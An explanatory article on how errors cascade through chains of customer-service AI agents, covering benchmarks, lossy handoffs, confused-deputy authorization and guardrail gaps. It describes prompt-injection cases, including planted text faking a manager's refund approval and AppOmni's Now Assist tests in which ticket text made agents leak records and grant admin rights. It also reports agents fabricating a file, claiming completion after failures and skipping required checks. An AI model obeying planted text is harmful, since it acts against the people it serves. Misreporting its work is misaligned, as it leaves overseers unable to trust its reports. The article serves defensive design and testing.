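# How failures spread through chains of customer-service AI agents, and the case for testing each agent's policies separately

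## Customer-service agent chains, their policies and containment

A customer-service agent consists of a large language model and the written instructions, tools and permissions that a company gives it to handle customers' requests. The tools are software functions that the model can call, for instance to look up an order or send a payment, and the permissions limit which records and accounts those functions can reach. Willison's *OpenAI Agents SDK* similarly describes an agent in OpenAI's programming library as a model with a system prompt (its standing instructions) and access to specific tools. Several agents form a chain when they handle one customer's case in turn, each working from what the earlier ones produced.

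Early service chatbots mostly answered questions. Chen, Liu and Yu (2026) point out in *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* that newer agents also change the company's records when they issue refunds, cancel orders and rebook flights. An error by one of these agents can therefore be a wrong payment, not just a wrong answer.

Companies try to prevent these errors by giving each agent a policy, a set of written rules on what it may do, must check and must refuse. An agent breaches its policy whenever it breaks one of these rules, even if no harm follows. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) divides breaches into forbidden actions, such as granting a change to a customer who does not qualify for it, and omitted steps, such as failing to identify the customer. Omitted steps are harder to see because the customer may well have been entitled to the outcome anyway.

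### Why companies divide the work

A company can give the whole job to one agent, with one long set of instructions and every tool. Dividing the job among several agents lets the company restrict what each one can do. For example, an agent that can only read the order database cannot pay anybody, however badly it goes wrong. Dividing the job also shortens each agent's instructions, and there is some evidence that this helps.

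In *Beyond IVR*, Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) wrote out support procedures for online shopping, loan applications and telecoms as graphs of steps, then ran 703 simulated conversations in two ways. In one, the agent had the entire procedure and all the tools in a single prompt. In the other, a control program gave it one step at a time, with only that step's tools, and chose the next step from the tool's result. A conversation scored zero if the agent skipped, added or reordered a tool call. Otherwise, the score measured how many details the agent entered correctly. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, averaged 0.56 with the long prompt and 0.72 with the stepwise one. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, averaged 0.65 with the stepwise prompt, higher than GPT-4o with the long one.

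Nearly all of GPT-4o's gain came from conversations in which something went wrong. With complete information and working tools, it scored 0.87 with either prompt. When a tool failed, it scored 0.51 with the long prompt and 0.86 with the stepwise one. The experiment supports narrow instructions, though the models are now old. Ordinary code chose the steps, so no model had to rely on another model's account of the case, and the experiment did not test what a company loses when agents pass cases to each other.

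A handoff is the message, summary or record by which one agent transfers a case to another. In the code that Willison reproduces, a triage agent can hand a conversation to a billing agent or a refund agent. In some chains, the agents work in a fixed sequence, each starting from what the previous one left. Others have an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to specialist agents and uses what they return. An orchestrator can send a doubtful answer back or ask a second specialist. But the specialists receive only the information the orchestrator gives them, so a mistake in its briefing can reach all of them.

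### A four-agent refund chain

An online shop might handle refunds with four agents in sequence. The intake agent checks the customer's identity, the records agent retrieves and summarises the order, the refund agent decides whether a refund is due and pays it, and the reply agent writes to the customer.

| Agent | Tools and permissions | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Read customer profiles, send a one-time code | Mark a customer as verified only after the code matches. After two failed attempts, stop and pass the case to a human. |
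| Records | Read the order database | Retrieve only the verified customer's orders. Take dates and prices from the database, never from the customer's message. Mark a missing detail as missing. |
| Refund | Read the order database, send payments | Refund only within 30 days of purchase. Pay no more than $100 without a manager's approval. Check the purchase date in the database before paying. |
| Reply | Read the payment record, send email, issue store credit | State only outcomes that the payment record shows. Offer at most $25 in credit for inconvenience. Promise no exceptions to the refund rules. |

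Suppose a customer writes on 20 March to return headphones bought on 3 March for $80. The intake agent sends a code, the customer enters it, and the case moves on as verified. The records agent finds the order and writes a summary with the purchase date and price. The refund agent looks up the purchase date itself, sees that 17 days have passed, and pays $80. The reply agent reads the payment record and tells the customer the money is on its way.

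The shop also has a workflow-level rule, meaning one where compliance depends on the whole case rather than on any single agent's step. No customer may receive more than $120 in refunds and credit combined in any 30 days without a manager's approval. The refund agent's policy allows a $100 refund, and the reply agent's policy allows a $25 credit. Together they total $125, which breaks the shop's cap even though all four agents followed their own rules.

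### Two meanings of containment

Managers of contact centres measure labour saved by "containment", the share of contacts that an automated system handles from start to finish without a human. Engineers who study failures use the same word for keeping a failure from spreading beyond the part where it began. In a chain of agents, this means that the next agent does not rely on an earlier agent's mistake, or at least that the mistake does not lead to a real action such as a payment. The contact-centre figure is better called the automation rate, so that "containment" can be kept for the engineers' meaning.

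A company can automate most requests and still fail to stop errors from spreading between agents. Suppose a shop's chain of agents receives 1,000 refund requests in a week and completes 950 without human involvement, giving it an automation rate of 95%. The records agent sometimes enters the delivery date in its summary where the purchase date should be, and the refund agent relies on that summary instead of looking up the order itself. As a result, 40 of the 950 customers receive refunds on orders that were too old to qualify, and none of them complains. The automation rate is still 95%, even though all 40 errors passed through the whole chain and resulted in payments.

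Improving one measure can even worsen the other. If the refund agent had detected the date mismatch and passed those 40 cases to a human, it would have contained the failure, but the automation rate would have fallen to 91%. A manager who watched only the automation rate would wrongly conclude that the week had gone worse.

Uncontained errors can also make the company legally liable. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a man had booked a flight after his grandmother died. A chatbot on the airline's website had suggested that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, but employees later told him that Air Canada did not allow this. The tribunal found that the airline owed him a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and it awarded him $650.88 in damages for negligent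 misrepresentation (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). It treated wrong information from a chatbot the same as wrong information on a fixed web page. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that the decision does not make clear whether the chatbot used AI, but under the tribunal's reasoning that makes little difference. By the same reasoning, if a shop's reply agent wrongly tells a customer she has 60 days to claim, the shop could owe a refund that its refund agent would have refused.

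### How benchmarks score a service agent

Most published figures on the reliability of service agents come from a family of tests that began with *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). *τ-bench* simulates two companies, a retailer with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. Each has a database, tools for reading and changing it, and a written policy. A second language model plays the customer, following a hidden script that sets out who the customer is and what they want. The agent sees the policy and the customer's messages, and has to find out the rest by asking questions and calling tools.

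When the conversation ends, a program compares the final state of the database with the one correct outcome. It also checks that the agent's messages contain any facts the customer needed, such as the amount of a refund. The task scores zero unless both checks pass. The wording of the conversation does not count, so the agent may take any route to the right result. Yao and colleagues revised the customers' scripts until the policy allowed only one outcome for each.

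τ²-bench (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecoms company whose customers have their own tools. The simulated customer has a simulated phone and can, for example, switch off airplane mode when the agent suggests it. Scoring in this domain checks whether required statements about the final state are true, such as that the phone has service again.

Scoring by outcome takes little work and is objective, but it misses some policy breaches. Yao and colleagues note that an agent can issue a return without the explicit confirmation that the policy demands and still pass. Such a run is a near miss, because it ends correctly although the agent skipped a required check. Refusals raise a similar problem. OpenRouter, a company that routes requests to many models, runs the airline test on them continuously. Its *τ²-Bench* page describes a task in which a customer asks to cancel a ticket that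 the policy says cannot be cancelled. The agent passes if the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that refused every request would also pass this task.

The test applies to a single agent that holds all the tools and does the work of the shop's four agents. In another task on OpenRouter's page, the agent correctly downgraded five reservations but told the customer that the saving was $14,965 when it was $23,553, and it scored zero. In the refund chain, this would be the reply agent's mistake after the other three agents had done their work correctly, but the score would be zero whichever agent made the mistake.

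Scores have risen a long way since 2024, but unevenly across domains. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* lists a best result of 99.1%, which leaves little room for higher scores on the telecoms tasks. On the airline tasks, OpenRouter's best result on 20 November 2026 was 80.0%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The top 28 entries were within four points of each other, too close to rank with much confidence because repeated runs of a single entry often vary by two or three points.

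Such numbers are hard to interpret partly because the tests have faults. According to its *Benchmark* page, Princeton HAL kept only 26 of the original airline test's 50 tasks after finding wrong answer keys and unclear instructions. Some keys required cancellations that the policy forbids, so an agent that followed the policy failed. Sierra, the company behind these tests, released *τ³-Bench* in March 2026. It corrects many of the older tasks and adds a banking test in which the agent must find the relevant rules among 698 internal documents. The best model completed about 25% of the banking tasks at release, and the best entry in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* now scores 51.3%.

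An average over single attempts says little about whether an agent will do the same thing tomorrow. In OpenRouter's runs, the same small model refused the forbidden cancellation once and carried it out another time, adding a promise of a $208 refund. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is

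pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded. An agent that succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts has a pass^1 of 90% on that task and a pass^4 of 3,060/4,845, or about 63%. The similar-looking pass@k, common in tests of programming, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the same agent pass@4 is 100%. A programmer can throw away three bad drafts, but a shop cannot take back three bad refunds so easily, and pass^k is the measure that fits its situation.

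Agents still succeed much less often when they must complete the same task on every attempt. Kang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 four times on each τ²-bench task, using their own setup, so their scores are not comparable with those on the leaderboards. Its success rate fell from 80% for a single attempt to 60% for all four on retail tasks, and from 64% to 46% on airline tasks. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks in a separate benchmark that covers retail, hotel and travel bookings, car insurance and internal support desks. Claude Opus 5, the best model they tested, succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. The open-weight model Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4% of single attempts and completed 17.6% of the tasks all 20 times.

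Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 are unreliable in different ways. If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would succeed in all 20 attempts on only about 0.03% of tasks. It did so on nearly half, so its failures must cluster on particular tasks, which a company might be able to find by testing and route to a person. Kimi-K3's failures are more scattered, so it may still fail on the eleventh attempt at a task it has handled correctly ten times.

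Li and colleagues also sorted the failed attempts by type. On average across models, about 80% involved trouble with tools, where the agent did not recover after a look-up found nothing or the system rejected an action. Sometimes the agent carried on as if the action had succeeded. In another 10%, the agent changed the records wrongly, sometimes while reporting that the job was complete. In a chain, the first reader of such a report is often another agent rather than a customer who might question it.

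## How a failure in one agent reaches the next

An agent in the middle of a chain rarely sees what the customer wrote or what the database returned to an earlier agent, so it has to decide how far to rely on the handoff it receives. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a cascade as an error that one agent passes on and the next accepts as valid input, often with wider consequences at each step. One faulty agent is enough to start a cascade, because later agents can follow their own policies exactly and still act on the error. A handoff can also do damage without containing an error, if it omits a restriction or carries a request that the sender had no right to make.

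### A false statement passes as fact

Suppose the database times out while the records agent is looking up a return. The customer's message says she bought the headphones on 3 March, so the agent enters that date in its summary, but she actually bought them on 3 January. The agent has breached its policy, which requires it to take dates from the database and mark missing details as missing. Its summary still looks like one from a successful lookup. The refund agent will catch the error if it checks the date itself, as its own policy requires. Otherwise, the shop refunds an order that is too old.

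The next agent cannot check some of the statements it receives. For example, when the intake agent marks a customer as verified, none of the other three agents can see whether the code matched. If the mark is wrong, the records agent will follow its policy and still retrieve another customer's orders.

Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026), in *LaunderBench*, measured how much of a model's doubt about a source carries over into its summary. They built 100 sets of five web pages about invented subjects. The pages in each set repeated one claim, such as a founding date, that traced back to a single weak source, such as an anonymous forum post whose author admitted to guessing. GPT-4o identified the weakness in 97 sets when asked directly about the sources. It then summarised each set, and a second GPT-4o step answered a question from the summary alone. The answer presented the claim as established in 76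 cases, and this fell to 3 when the researchers attached GPT-4o's own label for the source to the summary.

GPT-4o presented 72 of the 100 claims as established even when it had all five pages, so the handoff was not the only cause. It could identify a weak source when asked, but it did not apply that judgement in ordinary writing. The handoff made the omission harder to repair, because an agent that has only the summary cannot check the pages.

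The newer models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were more careful with the pages themselves, presenting none of the 100 weak claims as established. However, Jiao and colleagues ran the handoff test on only four older OpenAI models, so it is unclear how often a newer model would leave its doubts out of a summary.

A label also has to be correct. With labels from Claude Opus, the four models presented none of the weak claims as established and accepted all the well-sourced ones. When a weaker model produced the labels, it wrongly marked 41 of the weak claims as independently sourced, and the four models presented those claims as established in 159 of 164 answers. In the refund chain, a note that the purchase date came from the customer's message would warn the refund agent, but a note that wrongly named the database as the source would make the false date more convincing.

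Statements can also change as agents pass them along. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) sent claims from a fact-checking dataset through five agents in turn. The claims had no evidence for or against them. The researchers told each agent to write a short, verified summary for the next, but gave none of them new evidence. When one model ran all five stages, 75% of the summaries still meant the same as the original claim after the first agent, and 63% did after the fifth. In a chain of five different models, the share fell from 94% to 31%. More than half of that fall came at the fourth agent, so one model may have caused much of it.

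The agents altered claims much less when they also received each claim's source and a note on whether evidence supported it. In the chains that used one model throughout, over 96% of the claims then kept their meaning at every stage. Part of the improvement may come from the format, because these agents returned the claim in its own field, which makes it easier to copy. The claims were no better supported at the end than at the beginning, though the agents usually passed on the warning. All five models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the percentages are a poor guide to chains that run on today's leading models.

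An agent can make the next agent too certain without writing anything false. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes an "uncertain decision handoff", in which an agent has to choose one answer while still unsure and passes only that answer to the next agent. Suppose the customer has two orders for headphones, one from January and one from March, and does not say which pair she is returning. The records agent's summary has room for only one order number, and the agent enters the March order. The refund agent then checks the purchase date in the database, as it should, and finds that the order is 17 days old. It refunds the customer, even though the headphones in the parcel may be the January pair.

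Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, in which agents fill in fixed fields instead of writing free text. In their example, a travel assistant asks a booking agent for flights without mentioning the departure city. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is leaving from head office and books a flight from the wrong airport. On a form, the empty field for the departure airport would have prompted a question. Forms help expose missing information, but they can hide doubt. In the case of the two orders, a form with a single field for the order number would look complete even if the agent was unsure which order was meant.

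False statements become harder to remove once agents store them where other agents will find them. Reid and colleagues describe an episode from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name instead of reporting that there was no list. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although humans repeatedly told them it did not exist. If a shop lets its agents write notes on customers' accounts, a mistaken note could similarly mislead the agents that handle a customer's later cases.

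### A handoff keeps the facts and loses the rules on their use

Suppose the customer says the headphones were a surprise for her husband, who shares her email account, and asks the shop not to name them in any email. The intake agent writes that a verified customer wants to return headphones and prefers contact by email. This summary is accurate and includes everything the records and refund agents need. The reply agent then sends an email announcing a refund for the headphones. It has not broken its policy, because her request never reached it.

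In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured how often handoffs lose such restrictions. They wrote 36 scenarios in seven domains: customer support, scheduling, enterprise IT, human resources, legal compliance, medical administration and project management. Each scenario has a short transcript that mixes facts the next agent needs with sensitive details and rules on their use. The 72 rules include limits on who may learn something, bans on disclosing it, warnings that a statement is unconfirmed, and notes that someone said it in confidence.

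A model summarised each transcript for the next agent. A second model then graded how well each rule and fact had survived, giving 1 for a preserved item, 0.75 for a paraphrase, 0.35 for a weakened version and 0 for a missing item. The survival score is the average of these grades.

| Model | Rules, no word limit | Rules, 25-word limit | Facts, 25-word limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.98 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
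| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.98 |

In summary, Wang and colleagues say the word limit lowered rule survival from about 0.80 to about 0.57. Those figures fit DeepSeek-R1-32B, but the other two models started much higher. All three kept nearly all the facts. Under the limit, 25% to 39% of the rules disappeared completely, depending on the model, but none of the facts did. A more powerful flagship model did no better, scoring 0.53 for rules and 0.98 for facts. In the four customer-support scenarios, the rules scored 0.76 with GPT-5-mini and 0.58 with DeepSeek-R1-32B.

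Under the 25-word limit, warnings that a statement was unconfirmed scored 0.48 with GPT-5-mini and 0.38 with DeepSeek-R1-32B. When a handoff loses such a warning, the next agent receives the unconfirmed statement as fact. Notes that someone had spoken in confidence scored lower, at 0.29 and 0.08 respectively.

Without a word limit, the loss was modest, especially for GPT-5-mini. But the transcripts averaged only 29 words, and the unrestricted summaries were longer on average, so the models had little need to leave anything out. The researchers repeated the measurement on 493 records of agents' work from another group's privacy benchmark. Rules scored 0.47 in unrestricted summaries, which were about half as long as the originals, and 0.28 in shorter ones. Facts scored at least 0.95 in both. Real case histories probably resemble these records more than the 29-word transcripts.

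The researchers then tested whether the next agent would disclose a sensitive detail. They used 12 scenarios with four versions of the task, or 48 attempts per model, and varied only how the handoff expressed the rule.

| Rule in the handoff | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 38 | 35 |
| Vague ("use discretion") | 35 | 24 | 18 |
| Polite request not to disclose | 6 | 5 | 2 |
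| Explicit statement that the detail is confidential | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Direct order not to disclose | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The numbers are leaks out of 48. The vague rule failed in 73%, 50% and 38% of attempts, while both explicit versions failed in less than 7%. These counts cover exact phrases and known variants. A second scorer that also counted paraphrases found more leaks, including 8 for GPT-5-mini with the explicit statement, but the large drop still came between the vague rule and the polite request. A note to handle the headphones case sensitively would therefore do little for the customer, and the reply agent needs an instruction not to name the item.

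Leaving the sensitive detail out of the handoff worked better still. When the handoff contained a rule but no sensitive detail, neither GPT-5-mini nor DeepSeek-R1-32B leaked anything in 48 attempts. Reid and colleagues likewise advise companies to give agents only information that the agents may pass on. The reply agent does not need any information about the surprise or the husband, and it could write a good email without being told what the customer had returned.

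Wang and colleagues also tried attaching to each fact a list of permitted audiences and an instruction to mention the fact only to them. With correct lists, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B leaked nothing in 48 attempts, and Qwen3-32B leaked 4 times. When the researchers reversed the permissions, the three models leaked 44, 38 and 35 times, about as often as with no rule. Even misspelling a field name led to 23, 18 and 14 leaks. With only 5% of the entries wrong, GPT-5-mini leaked twice and DeepSeek-R1-32B three times.

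The correct lists came from the researchers' answer key, so the experiment shows that agents follow a correct list, but not that an agent could write one from a conversation. As with the source labels in the *LaunderBench* experiment, the next agent mostly does what the label requires, even when the label is wrong.

Two simpler remedies worked less well. When the researchers relied on prompts and templates to protect the information, GPT-5-mini still leaked it in 58 of 288 attempts and DeepSeek-R1-32B in 42. Automatically deleting forbidden phrases removed the exact wording but not always the meaning. In one case, the output no longer mentioned that a person had lost their job but asked the reader not to share the person's "employment status".

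A good handoff can protect information better than direct access to the conversation. Wang and colleagues gave a single agent the whole transcript, including the explicit rule, so no handoff could lose the rule. GPT-5-mini still leaked the protected detail in 20 of 48 attempts, and DeepSeek-R1-32B in 11. After a handoff that stated the rule clearly beside the detail, GPT-5-mini had leaked it only twice and DeepSeek-R1-32B once. The flagship model leaked only once in 48 attempts with direct access, so better models may largely solve the problem of agents ignoring a rule in the transcript. But the same model lost about as many rules as the others when it had to write a short summary.

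Further handoffs can make the loss worse. In a smaller experiment with three handoffs, when each agent recalled only part of the previous handoff, rule survival fell by another 0.38 for GPT-5-mini and 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1-32B between the first handoff and the third. When each agent received all of the previous handoff, the decline was too small to distinguish from chance. Leaks did not always increase, because later agents sometimes lost the sensitive detail along with the rule. A company that counted only leaks could miss that its chain was losing restrictions.

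### A less privileged agent uses a more privileged one

Permissions are meant to limit the damage any one agent can do. The shop's reply agent cannot send payments, so the most it can give away on its own is $25 in store credit. But it may be able to ask an agent with payment permissions to send money.

Suppose the shop lets any of its agents send payment requests to the refund agent. A customer whose headphones arrived late tells the reply agent that $25 is not enough. The reply agent has no authority to grant $60, but it asks the refund agent to pay her that amount for the delay. The refund agent looks up the order, sees that it is 17 days old and that $60 is below its $100 limit, and pays. Its policy covers dates and amounts but not which agents may request a payment or for what reason.

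Security engineers call a program in the refund agent's position a confused deputy. It has authority, and a party without that authority gets it to act on their behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the term with a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and choose a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. When a customer chose the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system checked only that the compiler could write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

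Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's "authority stemming from two sources". The customer's authority covered the debugging output and the compiler's own authority covered the statistics, but the compiler had no way to specify which one it was using. The refund agent likewise combines its own authority to pay up to $100 with a request from an agent that can grant only $25. Having a payment tool does not mean the agent is authorized to make this particular payment. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) found that the default settings of three widely used agent toolkits do not make this distinction.

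Language models make the problem harder to control. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a model's decision depends on the wording of its input and can differ from one run to the next, and the authority behind a request may have passed through several people, agents and services. Reid and colleagues add that developers do not generally train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them, so an agent tends to treat another agent's request as approved. They recommend that each request carry only the authority the task needs and that agents confirm permission at every privileged action. In the shop, the reply agent's request would then carry that agent's $25 limit, and an authorization check in code could refuse the $60 payment.

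The request may not come from the person using the system. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a user who asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text asking for a payment, and the orchestrator passes that request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user authorised it only to read. The finance agent has valid credentials, so the payment system accepts the transaction and the money goes to a stranger. The handoff left out a restriction, just as the intake agent's handoff left out the customer's request about emails.

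### Planted text arrives as a colleague's finding

A prompt injection is text that someone plants so that a model will treat it as instructions or trusted information. In a second-order injection, someone plants the text in a document or record that an agent working for somebody else later reads. In a chain, each agent that repeats the text makes it look more like the company's own information.

In the shop, a customer might write delivery instructions that resemble an internal note about an approved exception, then later ask for a $180 refund. The records agent finds the note in the database and writes in its summary that a manager has approved the full amount. Its policy directs it to rely on the database rather than the customer's message, but here the customer wrote part of the database. The refund agent needs a manager's approval for anything above $100, and the summary appears to confirm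 that approval. An agent that opened the order itself might notice that the note is in a field that customers fill in, but the summary doesn't include that detail.

In November 2025, the security company AppOmni reported that planted text could spread between agents in Now Assist, the AI system of ServiceNow, which sells software that companies use for help desks and other internal work. AppOmni's researcher Aaron Costello found that a user with few rights could plant text in a support ticket that affected an administrator's agent when it later read the ticket. The agent had only the harmless job of sorting tickets, but it called on a second agent that could read and change records, and the user obtained the contents of a ticket that ServiceNow's access controls had blocked them from seeing. In other tests, the agents gave a user administrator rights or emailed the contents of records outside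 the company. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on in all of these tests.

Three default settings made this possible. The available language models supported "agent discovery", which lets one agent find others to help with a task. Now Assist automatically put agents deployed to the same channel, such as a chat assistant, into the same team. It also made each newly published agent discoverable to the rest of its team. A company could therefore connect a harmless agent to a powerful one without intending to.

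By default, the agents also ran with the rights of the person who started the interaction, not the person who wrote the text. The administrator's agents were therefore confused deputies, acting with the administrator's authority on the ticket writer's instructions. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* explains that each later component checks access against the identity the previous one ran under. This check can stop an agent from exceeding the administrator's rights, but it does not verify that the administrator wanted the action.

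The Hacker News reported that ServiceNow told AppOmni the system was working as intended, and that it updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. Costello agreed that the behaviour was not a bug, but found it alarming for that reason. ServiceNow is right in the sense that no component malfunctioned, but each customer is still left to find and change settings that Costello says are easy to overlook.

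AppOmni advises companies to require human approval before agents use powerful tools, and to keep the setting that can override this requirement turned off. It also recommends putting agents into separate teams by task, so that an agent that reads tickets cannot call on one that changes records, and monitoring what agents do, which it sells a product to do. AppOmni's findings come from its own tests, and the AI Agent Index, an MIT catalogue of agent products, classes them as risk research, not an incident. They are separate from a vulnerability in the same product family that ServiceNow patched, according to CyberScoop.

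The shop's chain is less exposed than Now Assist in one respect. Its four agents work in a fixed order, so the records agent cannot call on a more powerful agent for help. But the refund agent comes next, so it will still receive whatever the records agent writes.

### Why checks can miss the middle of a chain

Guardrails are checks outside an agent's own reasoning that can block an input, an output or a tool call. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input guardrails in the company's programming library for agents run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final output. Developers can still attach these guardrails to any agent. A developer could give the refund agent an input guardrail and believe that it screens every handoff, but it would never run because that agent is third in the chain.

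In the false-approval case, an input guardrail on the intake agent would examine the customer's refund request, which is harmless. The planted text enters later, when the records agent reads the database. An output guardrail on the reply agent would examine an email correctly stating that the shop has paid $180, but by then the money has already gone.

Even at the start of the chain, an input guardrail may act too late. OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that these checks run alongside the model by default to save time, so the agent may already have used its tools when the guardrail detects a problem. Developers can make the agent wait for the check to finish, but this slows the reply.

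Tool guardrails cover the middle of a chain better. A developer attaches them to a tool, and they run before and after every call to it, whichever agent makes the call. They can reject the call or replace its result. They work only for function tools, which developers define themselves, not for tools that OpenAI hosts or built-in tools that operate a computer, run system commands or edit files. OpenAI advises developers who need checks throughout a chain to "put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect". Developers can also make a tool wait for a person's approval, even after a handoff.

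In the refund chain, such a check belongs at the payment tool. A tool guardrail there could stop the $180 payment if it looked for the manager's approval in a record that customers and agents cannot write to. If it relied on the refund agent's statement that a manager had approved, the planted text would get past this check too.

In the case of the surprise gift, an output guardrail that checked only the reply agent's final email would have no reason to block it. The email names the headphones, but the customer's request not to name them was lost at the first handoff, so the guardrail would also need access to her original message.

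## The case for testing each agent's policies separately

A chain can produce the right result even when one of its agents breaks its policy, because a later agent may catch the mistake or the customer may have been entitled to the outcome anyway. An end-to-end test, which runs the whole chain and scores the final result, records a success in either case. A per-agent policy test puts one agent in a controlled situation and scores whether it followed its policy, so it can find the breach whatever the rest of the chain does.

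The breach matters even if the customer got the right refund, because that result depended on a later agent's check or on the customer's honesty, and neither is guaranteed next time.

### How one agent can hide another's breach

In the refund chain as it stands, no later agent can see whether the customer's code matched. Suppose the shop closes this gap by letting the refund agent read the log of one-time codes and telling it to confirm a match before it pays. The intake agent, meanwhile, marks 10% of customers as verified without checking a code. The refund agent notices 95% of these cases and passes them to a human. The share of cases in which the chain pays an unverified customer is then

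0.10 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.005, or 0.5%.

If the shop runs 200 end-to-end tests on a chain whose intake agent skips the identity check for one customer in ten, each test has a 99.5% chance of ending properly. The chance of a perfect score is then 0.995^200, or about 37%. At the usual 95% confidence level, a perfect score rules out only failure rates above about 1.5%. With this refund agent next in the chain, the intake agent could skip nearly 30% of its checks and the chain's failure rate would still be below 1.5%.

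Testing the intake agent directly exposes the problem in far fewer tests. The shop needs 29 tests of the intake agent to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one breach, but 598 tests of the whole chain to have the same chance of seeing at least one failure.

Now the shop replaces the refund agent with a cheaper one that catches only half of the missing checks. The chain pays unverified customers in 5% of cases, ten times as often as before. Both agents are at fault, since the unchanged intake agent had been skipping the check all along, but the shop's engineers would probably blame the new refund agent.

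The calculation assumes that the two agents fail independently. If the same persuasive story from a customer misleads both, more than 0.5% of cases will get through, and the end-to-end tests will have a better chance of finding them. The example also counts every payment to an unverified customer as a failure, which favors end-to-end testing. A test that only compares the final records with the correct ones would pass many of these runs, since most people who ask for a refund on an account own it.

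### Near misses

A skipped check can go unnoticed even when only one agent is involved. Suppose an airline allows free cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and a customer says she booked this morning. The agent cancels the ticket without looking up the booking time. If the customer told the truth, the database ends up the same as it would have if the agent had checked.

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens using ToolGuard, a system for enforcing company policies that some of the same IBM researchers had published in 2025. In ToolGuard, language models match each rule in a policy document to the tools it restricts, then write a short Python function, called a guard, for each tool that changes records. In normal use, the guard runs just before the agent's tool call. If the call would break a rule, ToolGuard blocks it and prompts the agent to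 revise its plan.

The guards also show which look-ups a decision requires. To apply the 24-hour rule, the guard for cancellations needs to know when the customer booked, so its code retrieves the reservation. An agent that follows the policy needs the same information. Rabinovich and colleagues therefore replayed the guards on recorded conversations. Whenever a guard called for a look-up, their program searched earlier in the conversation for that look-up or another that returned the same information. What the customer had said did not count. A run was a near miss if the agent had changed a record without the necessary look-up but the final database was still correct.

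One of the researchers labelled about 400 conversations by hand to check the method. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched all of these labels. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex also found every near miss, but more than half of the cases it flagged were false positives. The researchers used Claude's code for the main experiment. In it, six models each handled the 50 tasks of a corrected τ²-bench airline test four times, for a total of 200 conversations per model.

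| Model | Conversations in which the agent changed a record | Near misses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 chat | 98 | 17 | 17% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 97 | 14 | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85 | 12 | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 116 | 14 | 12% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 93 | 8 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 144 | 12 | 8% |

The percentages in the last column, 8% to 17%, are shares of all conversations with a change, including those that ended wrongly. The share of successes that came from luck must therefore be higher. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, reached the right outcome in about 78 of its 200 conversations, so its 12 near misses make up at least 15% of its successes.

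Visible violations were a poor guide to near misses. Of the six models, GPT-5 chat had the lowest rate of detected policy violations, at 12%, and the highest rate of near misses. A company that chose its model by visible violations would have picked the one that most often skipped a check without a visible violation resulting.

Most near misses came when agents moved customers to different flights, and the look-up they skipped most often was the new flight's status. The researchers had added a tool for that look-up because the original test lacked one. The figures cover only one airline's rules on changing records, and leave out its rules on asking for confirmation or withholding information. Any errors in ToolGuard's interpretation of the rules would also distort the figures.

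Newer models also act before they have finished checking. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, each run with two programs, on 131 tasks that called for a single action, such as refunding a duplicate charge. A correct run needed six or seven look-ups on average. In 37% to 67% of the runs where the agent tried to act, depending on the model and program, it did so before completing the look-ups. Claude Opus 5 acted early in 39% of these runs with one program and 43% with the other, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 46% and 50%. Agents that finished the look-ups first nearly always succeeded.

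These rates are higher than those in *Near-Miss* partly because Lin and colleagues counted early actions regardless of outcome and their agents had to work out which look-ups a task required. In a second experiment, which is harder to explain away, the researchers made one decisive record unavailable and reran 43 of the tasks with three of the models. The models still acted in about half of the runs, so when they act correctly with the record available, that is weak evidence that they relied on it.

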